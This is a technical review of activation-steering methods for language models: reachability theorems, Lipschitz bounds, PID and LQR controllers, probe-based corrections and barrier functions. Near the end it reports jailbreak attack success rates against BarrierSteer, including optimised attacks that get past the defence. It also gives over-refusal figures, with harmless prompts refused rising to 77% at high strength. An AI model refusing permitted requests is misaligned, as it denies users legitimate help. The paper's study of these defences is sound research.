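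Prompts consist of tokens from a fixed vocabulary, so they can be listed one by one, and each produces one activation at a given layer and position. The squared distance between the activations of one steered prompt and one unsteered prompt is a function of the model's weights. For common designs this function is real-analytic, meaning that a power series describes it around every point. Such a function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of weights with total probability zero. Mishra and colleagues show that it isn't zero everywhere, so the two activations match with probability zero. Because there are only countably many pairs of prompts, the probability that any pair matches is also zero.

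Mishra and colleagues extend the result to difference-in-means vectors, which depend on the same weights. Someone could design a vector to force a match at one token, but the activations would then almost surely differ at the next.

They also searched for prompts whose activations matched the steered ones, using three models of about a billion parameters or fewer. An algorithm that recovers a prompt from its natural activations failed at the first token when given steered activations. The closest natural tokens mostly reproduced the original prompt, which led to unsteered replies. Adding up to 64 examples of harmful compliance to the prompt also made a model stop refusing, but its activations moved further from the steered ones as the number of examples grew. Similar behaviour can therefore come from quite different internal states.

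In control theory terms, the steered state is unreachable from the prompt. The proof gives a reason to distrust any model of the layers fitted only to natural activations, because steering produces activations outside the data it was fitted to. Tests of the unsteered language model don't cover these activations either, however many prompts they use.

The theorem doesn't help choose a strength because it concerns only exact matches. Even a push a billion times smaller than the activation would almost surely produce an activation that matches no natural one, yet nobody would expect it to do harm. How close steered activations come to natural ones is probably more relevant to damage, and Mishra and colleagues leave that question open. The theorem also doesn't cover rounding in compressed models, although an experiment with a model compressed to four bits gave similar results.

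### Separating angle from length

Splitting an intervention into two parts gives a more practical measure of distance. Aparin and Gaintseva (2026), in *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition*, describe an activation by its length and its cosine with the steering direction. The cosine is the activation's component along the steering direction divided by the activation's length, and it equals 1 when the activation points in the steering direction.

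The activation h = (2, 3, 1) from the first worked example has a length of 3.7 and a cosine of 0.53 with v = (3, 0, 4). Steering at α = 1 raises the length to 7.7 and the cosine to 0.91, and α = 2 raises them to 12.4 and 0.97. The first unit of α turns the activation sharply toward v, while the second mostly lengthens it. An activation twice as long at the same starting angle would need twice the α to turn by the same amount, so a fixed α turns some tokens' activations much more than others.

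Aparin and Gaintseva trained simple classifiers to detect truthfulness, sentiment or toxicity from the activations of seven models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. The classifiers did about equally well on the original activations and on activations all rescaled to the same length, but hardly better than chance when given only the length. The angle therefore carries nearly all the information about these concepts.

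Length still affected how much damage steering did. Aparin and Gaintseva compared two methods that turn each activation to the same chosen cosine. One restores the activation's original length, and the other lets it grow. At high cosines, restoring the length damaged predictions on ordinary text much more. With the cosine fixed at 0.7, making the activations 20% longer than the originals improved perplexity by a factor of about 1.8. Scores on the target behaviour stayed within about 2.5 percentage points across all the lengths tested.

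They suggest that at a fixed length, a strong concept leaves too little room for the other information in the activation. Alternatively, later layers may disturb a longer activation less. Each layer rescales its input, so its computation starts from nearly the same vector at either length, but what the layer adds back makes up a smaller share of the longer activation. The experiments don't show which explanation is correct. They also steered only one layer per model. The largest length increase tested was 20%, so the best length may be greater.

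Restoring the activation's original length after steering is nevertheless a common safeguard. *A Coin Flip Per Token* (2026) combines it with other limits on the steered activation and reports a sizeable improvement in fluency. Because the limits were applied together, that result doesn't show that restoring the length helped. Aparin and Gaintseva found almost no difference between plain addition and addition followed by rescaling.

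The distinction between turning an activation and increasing its norm also matters for feedback controllers, because either change can bring the component along v to its setpoint. Both count equally as success in control theory, but the classifier results suggest that only turning the activation changes the concept.

### Measured trade-offs between effect and fluency

Direct measurements also show damage growing slowly at first and then rapidly. In *Beyond Multiple Choice*, Braun, Eickhoff and Bahrainian (2025) steered thirteen models while the models summarised conversations, news and scientific papers, at strengths from −5 to 5 times the difference-in-means vector. Steering for topic became more effective up to a strength of 2, but at 5 the text had degraded so far that the topic score fell too. For sentiment in Llama 8B, similarity to reference summaries was stable between −1.5 and 1.5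 and declined outside that range. Steering towards toxicity, which safety training discourages, substantially damaged the summaries above a strength of 1.

As steering strength increased, the models first invented facts that suited the steered quality, then repeated words associated with it. We would expect repetition when a single word takes most of the probability, as in the four-token example. The invented facts are harder to detect because the summary still reads well, so a fluency test alone would set the strength too high for summaries. Larger models tolerated strong steering better. Adding an instruction to the prompt reduced the strength needed. Gemma 12B reached a given shift in sentiment at a strength of about 0.5 with the instruction and 1.5 without it.

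*On The Effectiveness-Fluency Trade-Off In LLM Conditioning* (Macocco, Rodríguez and colleagues, 2026) compared three steering methods with prompting and fine-tuning on four models and 60 concepts. Whenever steering made a base model write about the target concept, fluency and relevance to the prompt dropped considerably. The instruction-tuned versions of these models stayed fluent but largely ignored the steering. Prompting and fine-tuning were better than steering at introducing a concept, but steering was better at removing toxicity.

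Their most useful result for an operator is that the number of different words divided by the total number of words tracked fluency much better than perplexity did. Many steering studies judge fluency by the perplexity that an outside model assigns to the steered text. Across the combinations of model and method, this perplexity had a rank correlation of 0 with fluency as judged by a large language model, while the word ratio had a correlation of 0.81. Repetitive text is easy to predict, so its perplexity is low. The word ratio may work less well for methods whose damage is subtler than repetition. The criticism of perplexity doesn't apply directly to Taimeskhanov and colleagues or to Aparin and Gaintseva, who measured how well the steered model predicts text written by others.

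*Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) is the broadest comparison so far, covering 23 methods and 15 measures on two instruction-tuned Gemma 2 models. The intended effect and the side effects generally both grew with steering strength. No activation steering method achieved a stronger effect than a well-written prompt without also causing more side effects. One learned method raised the presence of the target concept by 1.30 points on a scale from 0 to 2, with an average loss of 0.12 on the normalised side-effect measures. Instruction-tuned models can therefore respond strongly to steering, and the resistance that Macocco and colleagues observed may depend on the method and strength.

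Yang and colleagues also chose one strength for each method using English prompts, then applied it to Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish prompts. Steering often still had the intended effect, but fluency and relevance tended to fall more than in English. A strength margin measured in one language may be too large for another, even when the steering still appears to work.

*Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment* (2026) reports a limit similar to the numerator of the strength margin. It tests eleven strengths from 0.4 to 100 and defines a fluency boundary as the largest strength at which average fluency is at or above a target, such as 80% of the maximum score. Unlike the numerator, this boundary can lie above the first failure, if fluency drops below the target at one strength and recovers at a higher one.

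## Bounding how an intervention spreads through the layers

A push at one layer can grow, shrink or change direction before it reaches the output. A bound on these changes holds for every prompt that meets its assumptions, including prompts nobody has tested. For example, if an operator knows that the later layers can never amplify a push more than fivefold, and that an output change of length 1 or less is harmless, they can treat any push shorter than 0.2 as safe without further testing.

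### The product of Lipschitz constants

The simplest bound multiplies the Lipschitz constants of the layers. A function's Lipschitz constant is the largest factor by which it can stretch the distance between any two inputs. Unlike a Jacobian norm, it covers changes of any size at every input.

*Spectral-Guided Diffusion* (2026) derives a bound of this kind for a standard layer:

layer constant ≤ (1 + n₁a)(1 + n₂m)

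Here a and m are the constants of self-attention and the MLP, and n₁ and n₂ are those of the rescaling steps before them. Each 1 comes from the residual stream, which carries its input forward unchanged. If n₁a and n₂m are both 0.1, the layer constant is 1.21 and the product over 32 layers is 446. If both are 1, the layer constant is 4 and the product is 1.8 × 10¹⁹.

Self-attention on its own has no finite Lipschitz constant. *The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention* (2020) proves this using a token whose vector is zero. To see why, suppose each token is a single number, and three tokens have the values 0, s and −s. The token at 0 attends equally to all three. A small nudge to it shifts its attention towards one of the others, and the further apart those are, the more its output moves. With all weights set to 1, the output moves by 1 times the nudge for s = 1, 67 times for s = 10 and 6,667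 times for s = 100.

The constant becomes finite if the activations have a maximum norm. *How Smooth Is Attention?* (2023) shows that it then grows at most in proportion to the square root of the number of tokens, so a prompt 100 times longer can have a bound ten times larger. Some inputs reach this growth rate over a range of prompt lengths, but a prompt of identical tokens has a local constant of 1 at any length. *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026), a review, lists several such local bounds and notes that they increase with prompt length and activation norm.

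Language models rescale activations before attention, which limits their length. *Interleaved Resampling and Refitting* (2026) uses this to prove that the Jacobian norm of a whole model has an upper limit that depends only on its weights and architecture. However, rescaling divides by the activation's length, so it stretches very short activations the most. A small constant ε prevents division by zero and caps the stretch at 1/√ε, or 316 for the common choice of ε = 10⁻⁵. With a = m = 1, the bound for 32 layers is then about 10¹⁶⁰. Only activations with a length close to zero are stretched by a factor of 316, and a working model is unlikely to produce them.

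*Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Constants* (2025) measures how much accuracy a model loses when its Lipschitz bound is kept small. A model with 145 million parameters, trained to keep its bound below 10, reached 21% accuracy on internet text. Matching an ordinary model's 39.4% required a bound of 10²⁶⁴. The model trained with that bound is almost certainly far less sensitive than the bound allows, because otherwise rounding errors alone would make it useless.

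Much of the slack comes from multiplying the layers' norms. Suppose one layer triples pushes in one direction and halves them in another, and the next layer halves pushes in the first direction and triples them in the second. Each layer has norm 3, so the product of the norms is 9, but together the two layers scale every push by only 1.5. Multiplying the Jacobians before taking the norm avoids this overestimate, but the result is valid only for small pushes near the prompts where the Jacobians were computed.

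### Measured Jacobian norms

Measured norms are much smaller than the worst-case constants, but they differ widely between models. *No Free Swap* (2026) measured the norms of "residual Jacobians" in two small models. In GPT-2-Medium, the average norm fell from 1.82 at layer 1 to 0.75 at layer 20, the only layer with a norm below 1 on every test input. In Pythia-410M, it rose from about 1.0 at layer 12 to about 12.3 at layer 23. If these figures cover only what a layer adds to the residual stream, as the name suggests, the full layer's norm can be up to 1 higher. Pythia-410M is only slightly larger than GPT-2-Medium, so an operator can't assume that a norm measured in one model holds for another of similar size.

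The norm is also a poor guide to how much a layer stretches a typical push, so *Chaos in reason* (2026) reports it alongside the average stretch of a randomly oriented push. For example, a layer with 1,000 dimensions that triples one direction and leaves the others unchanged has norm 3, but stretches random pushes by a factor of only 1.004 on average. The stretch of a steering vector probably falls between the two, since operators choose vectors that the model responds to.

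For steering on long prompts, Jacobians should be measured with the context included. *Dynamics of the Transformer Residual Stream* (2026) computes 1,000 exact Jacobians for each layer by passing one token's activation through the layer with no earlier tokens. A lone token can attend only to itself, so these Jacobians leave out the shifts in attention that make attention's Lipschitz constant infinite.

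### PID Steering's error dynamics

Feedback could in principle keep errors small even when the layers amplify them. PID Steering, which builds its vectors from the current average error, the sum of past errors and the latest change, comes with stability theorems to that effect. Nguyen and colleagues start by linearising each layer around the activations of the target prompts. Averaging over the training pairs gives

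e(k+1) = A(k)[e(k) − u(k)] + w(k)

where e(k) is the average error at layer k, A(k) is the average Jacobian and u(k) is the steering vector. Besides the differences between training pairs, the disturbance w(k) includes the curvature that linearising ignores.

With only the proportional term, u(k) = K_p e(k), and each layer multiplies the error by (1 − K_p)A(k). Let M be the largest norm of A(k) at any layer, and let q = M|1 − K_p|. If q is below 1, the error satisfies

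|e(k)| ≤ qᵏ|e(0)| + W/(1 − q)

where W is the largest disturbance. This is input-to-state stability: the effect of the starting error dies away, and a bounded disturbance causes only a bounded error. With M = 1.2, K_p = 0.5 and W = 0.1, the error eventually stays within 0.25.

Adding the integral term, with gain K_i, changes the stated condition to q + Mh < 1, where h is the size of K_i. A model whose layers stretch strongly leaves little room for either gain:

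| | M = 1.2 | M = 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Range of K_p allowed without the integral term | 0.17 to 1.83 | 0.8 to 1.2 |
| Limit on K_i at K_p = 1 | 0.83 | 0.2 |
| Limit on K_i at K_p = 0.9 | 0.73 | 0.1 |
| Limit on K_i at K_p = 0.5 | 0.33 | None works |

At M = 5, the operator has to remove between 80% and 120% of the average error at every layer to meet the condition. Weaker steering fails it. So does no steering, because K_p = 0 gives q = M, even though the unsteered model works normally. The condition concerns whether the steered prompts converge on the target activations, so it does not show whether the model is fragile or the text is good.

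Nguyen and colleagues report that, at K_p = 1, the stability interval for K_i is ±0.23 for Gemma-2-9B-it and ±0.1355 for Gemma-2-2B. If those intervals come from this condition, M is about 4.3 for the 9B model and 7.4 for the 2B model, so both are closer to the demanding column of the table.

### An error in the stability proof

The proof of the condition with the integral term contains a sign error. Nguyen and colleagues replace the error and its running total with their lengths, which gives a matrix with rows (q, Mh) and (1, 1). Stability requires both eigenvalues of this matrix to be smaller than 1 in size. The proof takes the determinant to be q + Mh, but it is q − Mh. With the correct sign, the larger eigenvalue is

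[1 + q + √((1 − q)² + 4Mh)]/2

which exceeds 1 for any positive Mh. With q = 0 and Mh = 0.5, for example, it is 1.37. The matrix ignores the minus sign through which the integral term corrects errors, so it counts every correction as a further disturbance.

PID Steering may still be stable even though the proof fails. In the simplest case, where the error is a single number and every layer multiplies it by the same positive factor, a positive K_i that meets the condition makes the loop stable. But the published intervals also include negative values of K_i, which make the same loop diverge.

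The condition can also fail with a positive K_i if the layers reverse a direction. Suppose each layer multiplies the error by −1.2, with K_p = 1 and K_i = 0.1. Then q + Mh is only 0.12, but the error grows by about 11% per layer, or roughly 27-fold over 32 layers. Nguyen and colleagues report that the average Jacobian does not reverse the direction of the initial error, so the steering direction may be safe, but their theorem covers all directions.

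The theorem that adds a derivative term assumes that the loop with proportional and integral terms is stable, so that stability needs another proof. The result for proportional control alone doesn't depend on the faulty step.

All three versions have a further gap. The theorems require a bounded disturbance, but w(k) includes terms that grow with the square of the distance between steered and target activations. Nguyen and colleagues argue that this distance stays bounded because the loop is stable, but stability is what they are trying to prove. A complete argument would have to show that the distance starts small enough to keep the squared terms from dominating.

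### What PID Steering achieved

Nguyen and colleagues tested PID Steering on 1,000 prompts that tend to elicit toxic text. A classifier labelled 4.17% of Gemma-2-2B's continuations toxic without steering and 0.51% with it. For Llama-3-8B, the share fell from 5.80% to 0.72%. Side effects were small. Accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, fell from 53.1% to 51.3% for Gemma and from 65.3% to 64.5% for Llama. Perplexity on Wikipedia text rose by 9% for Gemma and 6% for Llama.

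The proportional term alone produces most of the reduction in toxicity. Mean-AcT, which has only that term, reached 0.68% and 1.21%. Its improvement over unsteered text is far larger than the gap between the two methods, which is about the size of the variation between runs. When Skifstad and colleagues repeated the comparison, Mean-AcT did better on Gemma-2-2B (0.50% against 0.86%) and the two methods were level on Llama-3-8B.

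The gain sweep on Gemma-2-2B is more informative. Toxicity fell sharply as K_i rose from 0 to 0.05, then levelled off. High integral gains made the results worse again, particularly at K_p = 0, and adding a derivative term countered this. Nguyen and colleagues interpret the deterioration as instability. That would fit the theory, but the sweep measured toxicity rather than the error from layer to layer, and a larger K_i also increases the total steering. If M is 7.4, the condition fails for every K_i at K_p = 0, so the sweep doesn't locate the predicted threshold either.

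### How Activation-LQR computes its correction

Activation-LQR computes each intervention from the current activation and accounts for the remaining layers. Skifstad and colleagues linearise each layer around the average activations of the target prompts, which gives one Jacobian A per layer. They then set two LQR weights, Q to penalise deviations from the target and R to penalise large interventions.

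The solution works backwards from the last layer. With a single number in place of each matrix, the gain K and the cost-to-go S, which is the future cost per unit of squared deviation, are

K = A·S_next/(S_next + R)

S = A²·R·S_next/(S_next + R) + Q

This backward calculation is the Riccati recursion. Suppose A = 1.2 at every layer, all weights are 1 and S starts at 1. From the last layer backwards, the gains are 0.60, 0.76 and 0.79, and then barely change. Gains are higher at early layers because a deviation there is penalized at every later layer. With a gain of 0.79, each layer multiplies the deviation by 1.2 − 0.79 = 0.41 instead of 1.2. Increasing the weight on effort tenfold lowers the settled gain to 0.49 and raises that factor to 0.71.

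While the model runs, the controller multiplies the error in the measured feature, β* − v·h, by Kv and adds the result to the activation h. K is now a matrix, so the push can point in a different direction from v to allow for how later layers will rotate it. The target is β* = λμ, where μ is the length of the difference-in-means vector at that layer and λ, set by the operator, acts as the steering strength. In the three-number example μ is 5, so λ = 1 gives a target of 5. The prompt's component is 2, so the error is 3, and a gain of 0.79 would give a push of about 2.4.

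Computing the Jacobians takes a lot of memory, but it only happens once. For Llama-3-8B, the stored gains take 2 GB, and steering slows generation from 47 to 34 tokens per second.

### The tracking bound as a computable margin

Skifstad and colleagues bound the distance between the steered activation and the planned trajectory. Their bound adds up the starting deviation and the errors at each layer, each multiplied by the stretching that follows. Replacing the layer-specific quantities with constants gives a simpler version:

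d(k+1) = ρ d(k) + e + (L/2) d(k)²

Here d(k) is the largest possible deviation at layer k, and ρ is the factor by which a layer and its correction together multiply the deviation. The letter e now stands for a fixed error, which arises because averaging activations does not produce a path the model would follow. L measures curvature, or how quickly the linear approximation worsens as the deviation grows.

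Take ρ = 0.8, L = 0.1 and e = 0.1. The deviation stays constant where 0.05d² − 0.2d + 0.1 = 0, which gives d = 0.59 and d = 3.41. Below 3.41, the bound falls or rises towards 0.59. Above 3.41, the squared term outgrows the correction and the bound increases without limit:

| Starting deviation | Bound after 10 layers | After 20 layers | After 30 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.69 | 0.61 | 0.59 |
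| 3 | 2.28 | 1.33 | 0.80 |
| 3.5 | 3.76 | 5.24 | 422 |
| 4 | 7.52 | Over 10¹⁵ | Larger still |

When the bound rises, the theorem no longer guarantees anything useful, but the real deviation may not rise. In a model with few layers, though, the guarantee can still be useful slightly above the threshold, as the figure of 3.76 after ten layers shows.

An operator can use the threshold to calculate a margin before generating any text. If prompts start with a deviation of at most 1.5, the margin is 3.41/1.5, or about 2.3. If the starting deviation grew in proportion to λ while ρ, e and L stayed the same, λ could more than double before the guarantee stopped holding. This would be a cautious lower limit on the strength margin for the requirement that activations settle near their targets, but it would not cover fluency or correct answers.

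This margin is sensitive to its inputs. In general the threshold is

d_max = [(1 − ρ) + √((1 − ρ)² − 2Le)]/L

and it exists only if (1 − ρ)² is at least 2Le. Raising ρ from 0.80 to 0.85 cuts the threshold from 3.41 to 2.00, and at ρ = 0.86 there is no threshold left. Doubling e or L uses up the guarantee too. A person quoting such a margin should therefore say how uncertain each constant is.

### Where the theorem and the controller differ

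The theorem assumes a controller that corrects the whole deviation from the planned trajectory, but the one Skifstad and colleagues use on live prompts corrects only the error along v. It doesn't correct deviations at right angles to v, so the layer's own Jacobian determines whether they grow. If the Jacobian stretches any such direction by 1.2, ρ is at least 1.2 for this controller, however large K is, and the simplified bound does not converge.

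The bound on the feature error also requires the planned trajectory to have exactly the target component β*, but the trajectory is the average of the target prompts, and its component can differ from β*. In the three-number example, the average has a component of 6.4 and the target is 5λ, so they match only at λ = 1.28. At other values of λ, the difference adds to the error.

Both gaps look fixable by planning a trajectory that meets the targets and computing ρ from the correction the controller actually applies. The resulting margin might be small or zero.

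### Evidence that the layers are locally linear

Reusing one set of gains for every prompt works only if a layer's Jacobian changes little between prompts. Skifstad and colleagues computed 50 Jacobians at each layer of Gemma-2-2B and scored how similar the dominant directions of each pair were, on a scale from 0 to 1. For unrelated prompts, the score reached about 0.8 in early and late layers and was lower in the middle. Even for prompts about the same concept, it was only around 0.5 in the middle layers.

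These scores are well above those of random matrices, but they don't measure how much each layer amplifies a push, which matters most for stability. Doubling every entry of one Jacobian leaves the score unchanged, so two layers could score 1 even if one stretches pushes twice as much as the other. The score also compares only the layers' output directions, not the input directions to which they respond.

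Skifstad and colleagues also estimated the curvature constant L from samples. They tracked planned trajectories from random prompts, calculated the L that each run implied and kept the largest value at each layer. The resulting bound held in 10 test runs. This is weak evidence about rare failures, because a bound that failed in 1% of runs would still have about a 90% chance of holding in all 10. They mention a statistical method that would estimate the true maximum with a stated confidence, which would make the guarantee considerably more credible.

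On unusual prompts, such as Japanese text steered towards a trajectory for computer code, the bound became looser while the actual tracking stayed stable. The bound therefore erred on the safe side, but it is least informative where testing is hardest.

### Toxicity, fluency and general knowledge

Activation-LQR reduced toxicity more than any other method on most of the models tested. The table compares it with the PID controller that measures the live error and uses the same kind of target:

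| Model | Toxic replies: unsteered | Activation-LQR | Live PID | Perplexity: unsteered | Activation-LQR | Live PID |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 4.40% | 0.04% | 0.04% | 8.89 | 11.88 | 191.95 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 4.16% | 0.18% | 0.80% | 8.95 | 12.26 | 11.68 |
| Qwen-2.5-3B | 3.40% | 0.12% | 0.66% | 8.96 | 22.35 | 375.94 |
| Llama-3-8B | 5.14% | 0.12% | 0.66% | 6.74 | 8.35 | 8.10 |
| Qwen-2.5-14B | 3.26% | 0.12% | 0.60% | 8.30 | 9.01 | 8.17 |
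| Llama-3.1-70B | 5.64% | 1.12% | 2.32% | 7.65 | 7.89 | 6.66 |

The two very high perplexities show that measuring the live error does not prevent oversteering. On Qwen-2.5-3B, live PID raised the share of different words from 0.18 to 0.40 while perplexity rose 42-fold, which suggests varied but incoherent text. This qualifies the earlier finding that the share of different words tracks fluency better than perplexity does, so an operator should check both measures.

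The strength margins of live PID and Activation-LQR can be compared by sweeping λ. On especially toxic prompts, live PID cut Llama-3-8B's toxic replies to 2.7% at λ = 1, and Activation-LQR cut them to 3.7% at λ = 2. If the operator requires the share of distinct words to be at least 0.15, live PID passes at λ = 1 and fails at 1.5, so its strength margin is between 1 and 1.5. Activation-LQR passes at 2.5, the highest setting tested, so its margin is at least 2.5/2 = 1.25. Activation-LQR meets the requirement at higher λ, but each unit of λ has less effect, and these data don't show which controller has the larger margin at equal effect.

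In the truthfulness tests, Activation-LQR made two Qwen models more truthful but lowered their accuracy on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. Skifstad and colleagues used questions based on common misconceptions and multiplied the share of truthful answers by the share of informative ones. Activation-LQR raised this score from 53.2% to 76.3% on Qwen-2.5-14B, but MMLU accuracy fell from 78.8% to 71.7%. On the 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, the score rose from 55.3% to 84.7% and MMLU accuracy fell from 82.8% to 75.4%. Llama-3-8B's MMLU accuracy did not fall. A competing method, ODESteer, reached 71.6% on Qwen-2.5-14B with MMLU accuracy at 78.1%, so most of the gain in truthfulness was possible with little loss of general knowledge.

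The same controller had lowered Qwen-2.5-14B's MMLU accuracy by less than one point in the toxicity tests. The damage therefore depends on the behaviour being steered, and an operator can't assume that a λ that is safe for one behaviour is safe for another. Nor can an operator predict this loss of accuracy from the tracking bound, which limits the distances between activations but not how those distances affect answers.

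A bound along v is also of little use if v does not capture the feature. *Steering Robustness into World Action Models via Mechanistic Interpretability and Optimal Control* (Hong, Skifstad and colleagues, 2026) applied a related controller to models that predict video and robot actions. In two of these models, a few directions separated the activations of normal and disturbed inputs. A third model, LingBot-VA, showed little separation, and steering it had little effect. Checking for separation first takes little effort. Without separation, a good tracking bound would guarantee control of the wrong quantity.

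### How far this is from an LQR margin

Activation-LQR's bound applies over the layers of a single pass and for a limited range of starting deviations, with constants estimated from samples, whereas the classical LQR margin in continuous time holds from any starting point and for as long as the system runs. Skifstad and colleagues plan each token separately and reapply the controller at the next one, so the bound doesn't cover errors that pass from token to token through the text and the stored keys and values.

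The classical margin would also protect against the wrong error, because it covers errors in the plant's response to its input. In Activation-LQR, software adds the push directly to the activation, so the immediate response is known almost exactly. The uncertainty is in A, each layer's effect on what it receives. With the one-number gain of 0.79, the deviation shrinks as long as A lies between −0.21 and 1.79. If a prompt makes the layers stretch deviations by a factor of 2, the deviation grows by 21% per layer, even though the gain is optimal for A = 1.2.

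A margin in A would therefore be more useful to an operator than the classical margin. Computing it would require measuring how the full Jacobians, including their sizes, vary across prompts when the correction along v is applied to each. Skifstad and colleagues already compute such Jacobians, but still need to report how much these Jacobians stretch deviations under the controller, both on average and for the worst prompts.

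## Keeping activations inside an allowed region

Activation-LQR holds a feature at a target value, so it pushes every activation that misses the target, even when the reply would have been harmless. Other methods set a limit and correct an activation only when it crosses that limit. This should reduce side effects, since most replies need no steering. Guaranteeing that such a method works means proving that the activation stays inside the allowed region for as long as the model runs, rather than that it reaches a particular value.

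### The smallest correction

The simplest of these methods is LiSeCo (Linear Semantic Control; Cheng and Amo Alonso, 2024). LiSeCo first trains a small classifier, called a probe, at each layer to estimate a property of the text, such as toxicity, from one activation h. The probe computes a score w·h, where w is a vector of learned weights, and converts the score into a probability. The operator chooses the highest acceptable probability, which corresponds to a limit c on the score.

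If the score exceeds c, LiSeCo needs the shortest vector u that satisfies w·(h + u) = c. Any part of u at right angles to w would add length without changing the score, so the shortest u points along w. Substituting u = kw and solving for k gives

u = (c − w·h) w/|w|²

If the score is already within the limit, u is zero. A lower limit works the same way.

If the probe's direction w has length one, the score is 3 and the limit is 1, LiSeCo subtracts 2 along w, which brings the score to exactly 1. But the concept's true direction, which later layers respond to, may differ from w. If it is 30° away and the activation also scores 3 along it, the same subtraction lowers that score by only 2 × cos 30° = 1.73, to 1.27. This is still above the limit, because LiSeCo's guarantee covers only the probe's score.

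A stricter limit of 0.69 would bring this activation's concept score down to 1, but it wouldn't help with every activation. With the original limit, an activation that scores 0.9 on the probe gets no correction, however high its concept score is. If activations can have a length of up to 20, one with a probe score of 1 can still score about 10.9 along a direction 30° from the probe's.

The formula in LiSeCo's main theorem is the one to implement, because the version printed with the proof omits the conversion from probability to score. With a limit of 0.5%, the correct target score is −5.3. The misprinted formula gives 0.5, which corresponds to a probability of 62% on the probe.

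### From activations to text

Cheng and Amo Alonso tested LiSeCo on Llama-3-8B, Gemma-2-2B and Mistral-7B. In the better layers, the probes classified held-out text with about 90% accuracy for toxicity, 80% for sentiment and nearly 100% for English versus Spanish. LiSeCo then corrected the activations in roughly the last two-thirds of the layers. The corrected activations scored within whatever range the operator chose, which follows from the algebra.

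The generated text followed the limit less closely. Lowering the limit reduced the share of toxic or negative replies, but even extreme limits did not eliminate them, and toxicity responded over a narrower range than sentiment. Steering from English to Spanish worked best. A separate language classifier rated the replies as Spanish with an average probability of 0.99 for Llama and Mistral and 0.91 for Gemma. When the prompts were computer code, which the probes had not seen in training, the averages fell to 0.89 for Llama, 0.93 for Mistral and 0.29 for Gemma. On unfamiliar prompts, Gemma often switched to French or Portuguese, which the probe was not trained to exclude because it was trained only to separate English from Spanish.

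The gap between activations and text is clearer in a test of which layers to steer. Correcting only Llama's last layer satisfied the probe at that layer, close to where the model chooses a token, but the average probability of Spanish was only 0.40. Correcting all layers from layer 8 onwards raised it to 0.99.

Cheng and Amo Alonso need a much stronger assumption to extend the guarantee to text. At every possible activation, the probe must give the same score that the model's output would receive after the remaining layers. They acknowledge that this rarely holds. A linear probe would have to match the combined effect of many nonlinear layers, including at steered activations that no prompt produces. The assumption also treats the current activation as if it determined the whole reply, even though the reply also depends on tokens the model chooses later.

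For toxicity and sentiment, the same classifier labelled the probes' training data and evaluated the steered replies, so the results can't reveal toxic text that the classifier misses.

### Invariance and barrier functions

In control theory, a set of states is forward invariant if every path that starts inside it stays inside. This is hard to achieve for a machine because its inputs are limited. A car heading for a wall at 100 km/h from five metres away has not hit it yet, but no brake can stop the car in time. Engineers therefore look for a smaller set of states from which the available input can always keep the machine inside the allowed region.

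A barrier function b describes such a set. It is positive inside the set, zero on the boundary and negative outside. The controller must keep

rate of change of b ≥ −γb

where γ is a positive constant. In a version with separate steps and γ = 0.5, b can fall from 4 to no lower than 2, then 1, then 0.5, so it approaches zero without crossing it. Far from the boundary the controller can permit almost any movement, and near it very little. If b is negative, the condition forces it back up towards zero. A control barrier function is one for which some available input can always meet this condition.

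In a language model, the hard part is finding an allowed set that corresponds to acceptable text and showing that this correspondence holds over a whole reply. Keeping activations in the set is much easier, because software can move an activation by any amount. LiSeCo puts them there at each steered layer.

### Barriers across tokens

*BarrierSteer* (Tran, Verma and colleagues, 2026) applies barrier functions with each token as a time step, so the change in activation from one token to the next serves as the velocity. It trains small neural networks to distinguish the layer 20 activations of safe replies from those of unsafe replies, and uses these networks as the barrier functions. When b is negative at the new activation, BarrierSteer makes the smallest change to the velocity that satisfies the barrier condition.

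Suppose the barrier b is linear, γ is 0.01, the previous token had b = 1, and the model's next activation would have b = −3. BarrierSteer replaces that activation with one that has b = 1.03. If the previous token also had b = −3, the replacement has b = −2.97. The rule therefore stops an activation from leaving the region, but with a small γ it can take many tokens to bring back one that is already outside.

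Tran and colleagues prove that the allowed set is locally forward invariant, provided their approximation of the dynamics holds over one step. Their barriers are curved, and successive tokens can have very different activations, so a full step could still end outside the set. The theorem does not cover a whole reply. They state that the guarantee also depends on the learned barrier capturing what makes text unsafe.

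Against nine standard attacks that try to extract harmful replies, BarrierSteer cut the average success rate from 51% to 1% on Ministral-8B and from 20% to zero on Gemma-2-9B. An attack optimised against the defended model still succeeded 20% of the time on Ministral and 53% on Gemma. We can't tell from success rates alone whether the activations left the allowed set or the set included activations that produce harmful replies.

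In BarrierSteer, γ acts as the steering strength. The results for Qwen2-1.5B show its cost:

| γ | Optimised attacks that succeed | Harmless prompts refused | MMLU (general knowledge) | GSM8K (mathematics) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | 62% | 28% | 55.7% | 24.9% |
| 0.001 | 57% | 28% | 55.7% | 13.0% |
| 0.01 | 25% | 29% | 55.7% | 13.0% |
| 0.1 | 13% | 60% | 50.2% | 12.4% |
| 1 | 3% | 77% | 37.8% | 7.3% |

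Tran and colleagues use γ = 0.01. If an operator allows the model to refuse at most 40% of harmless prompts, the strength margin is between 1 and 10, so the cautious figure is 1.

Qwen's mathematics score halves even at BarrierSteer's weakest setting, although Tran and colleagues describe general abilities as preserved. Qwen scored about the same with activation addition, directional ablation and SaP, an earlier constraint method, while the other three models showed no comparable drop with BarrierSteer. The drop may therefore come from how the steered versions of Qwen were run rather than from the steering itself.

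Operators can also combine barriers. Tran and colleagues do this with a smooth function that never exceeds the smallest b, so every barrier is satisfied when the function is positive. On harmful prompts from 14 categories, Qwen2-1.5B gave harmful replies 22.8% of the time without steering, 4.7% on average with one barrier and 0.9% with all 14.

### A barrier within one token

ODESteer, one of the methods that Skifstad and colleagues compared with Activation-LQR, also uses a barrier, but applies it over the small steps of a single steering intervention. In *ODESteer*, Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2026) estimate the ratio of how common an activation is among examples of the target behaviour to how common it is among counterexamples, and use the logarithm of this ratio as b. ODESteer moves the activation in many small steps that increase b, recomputing the direction at each one. Activation addition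 corresponds to a single step in a fixed direction.

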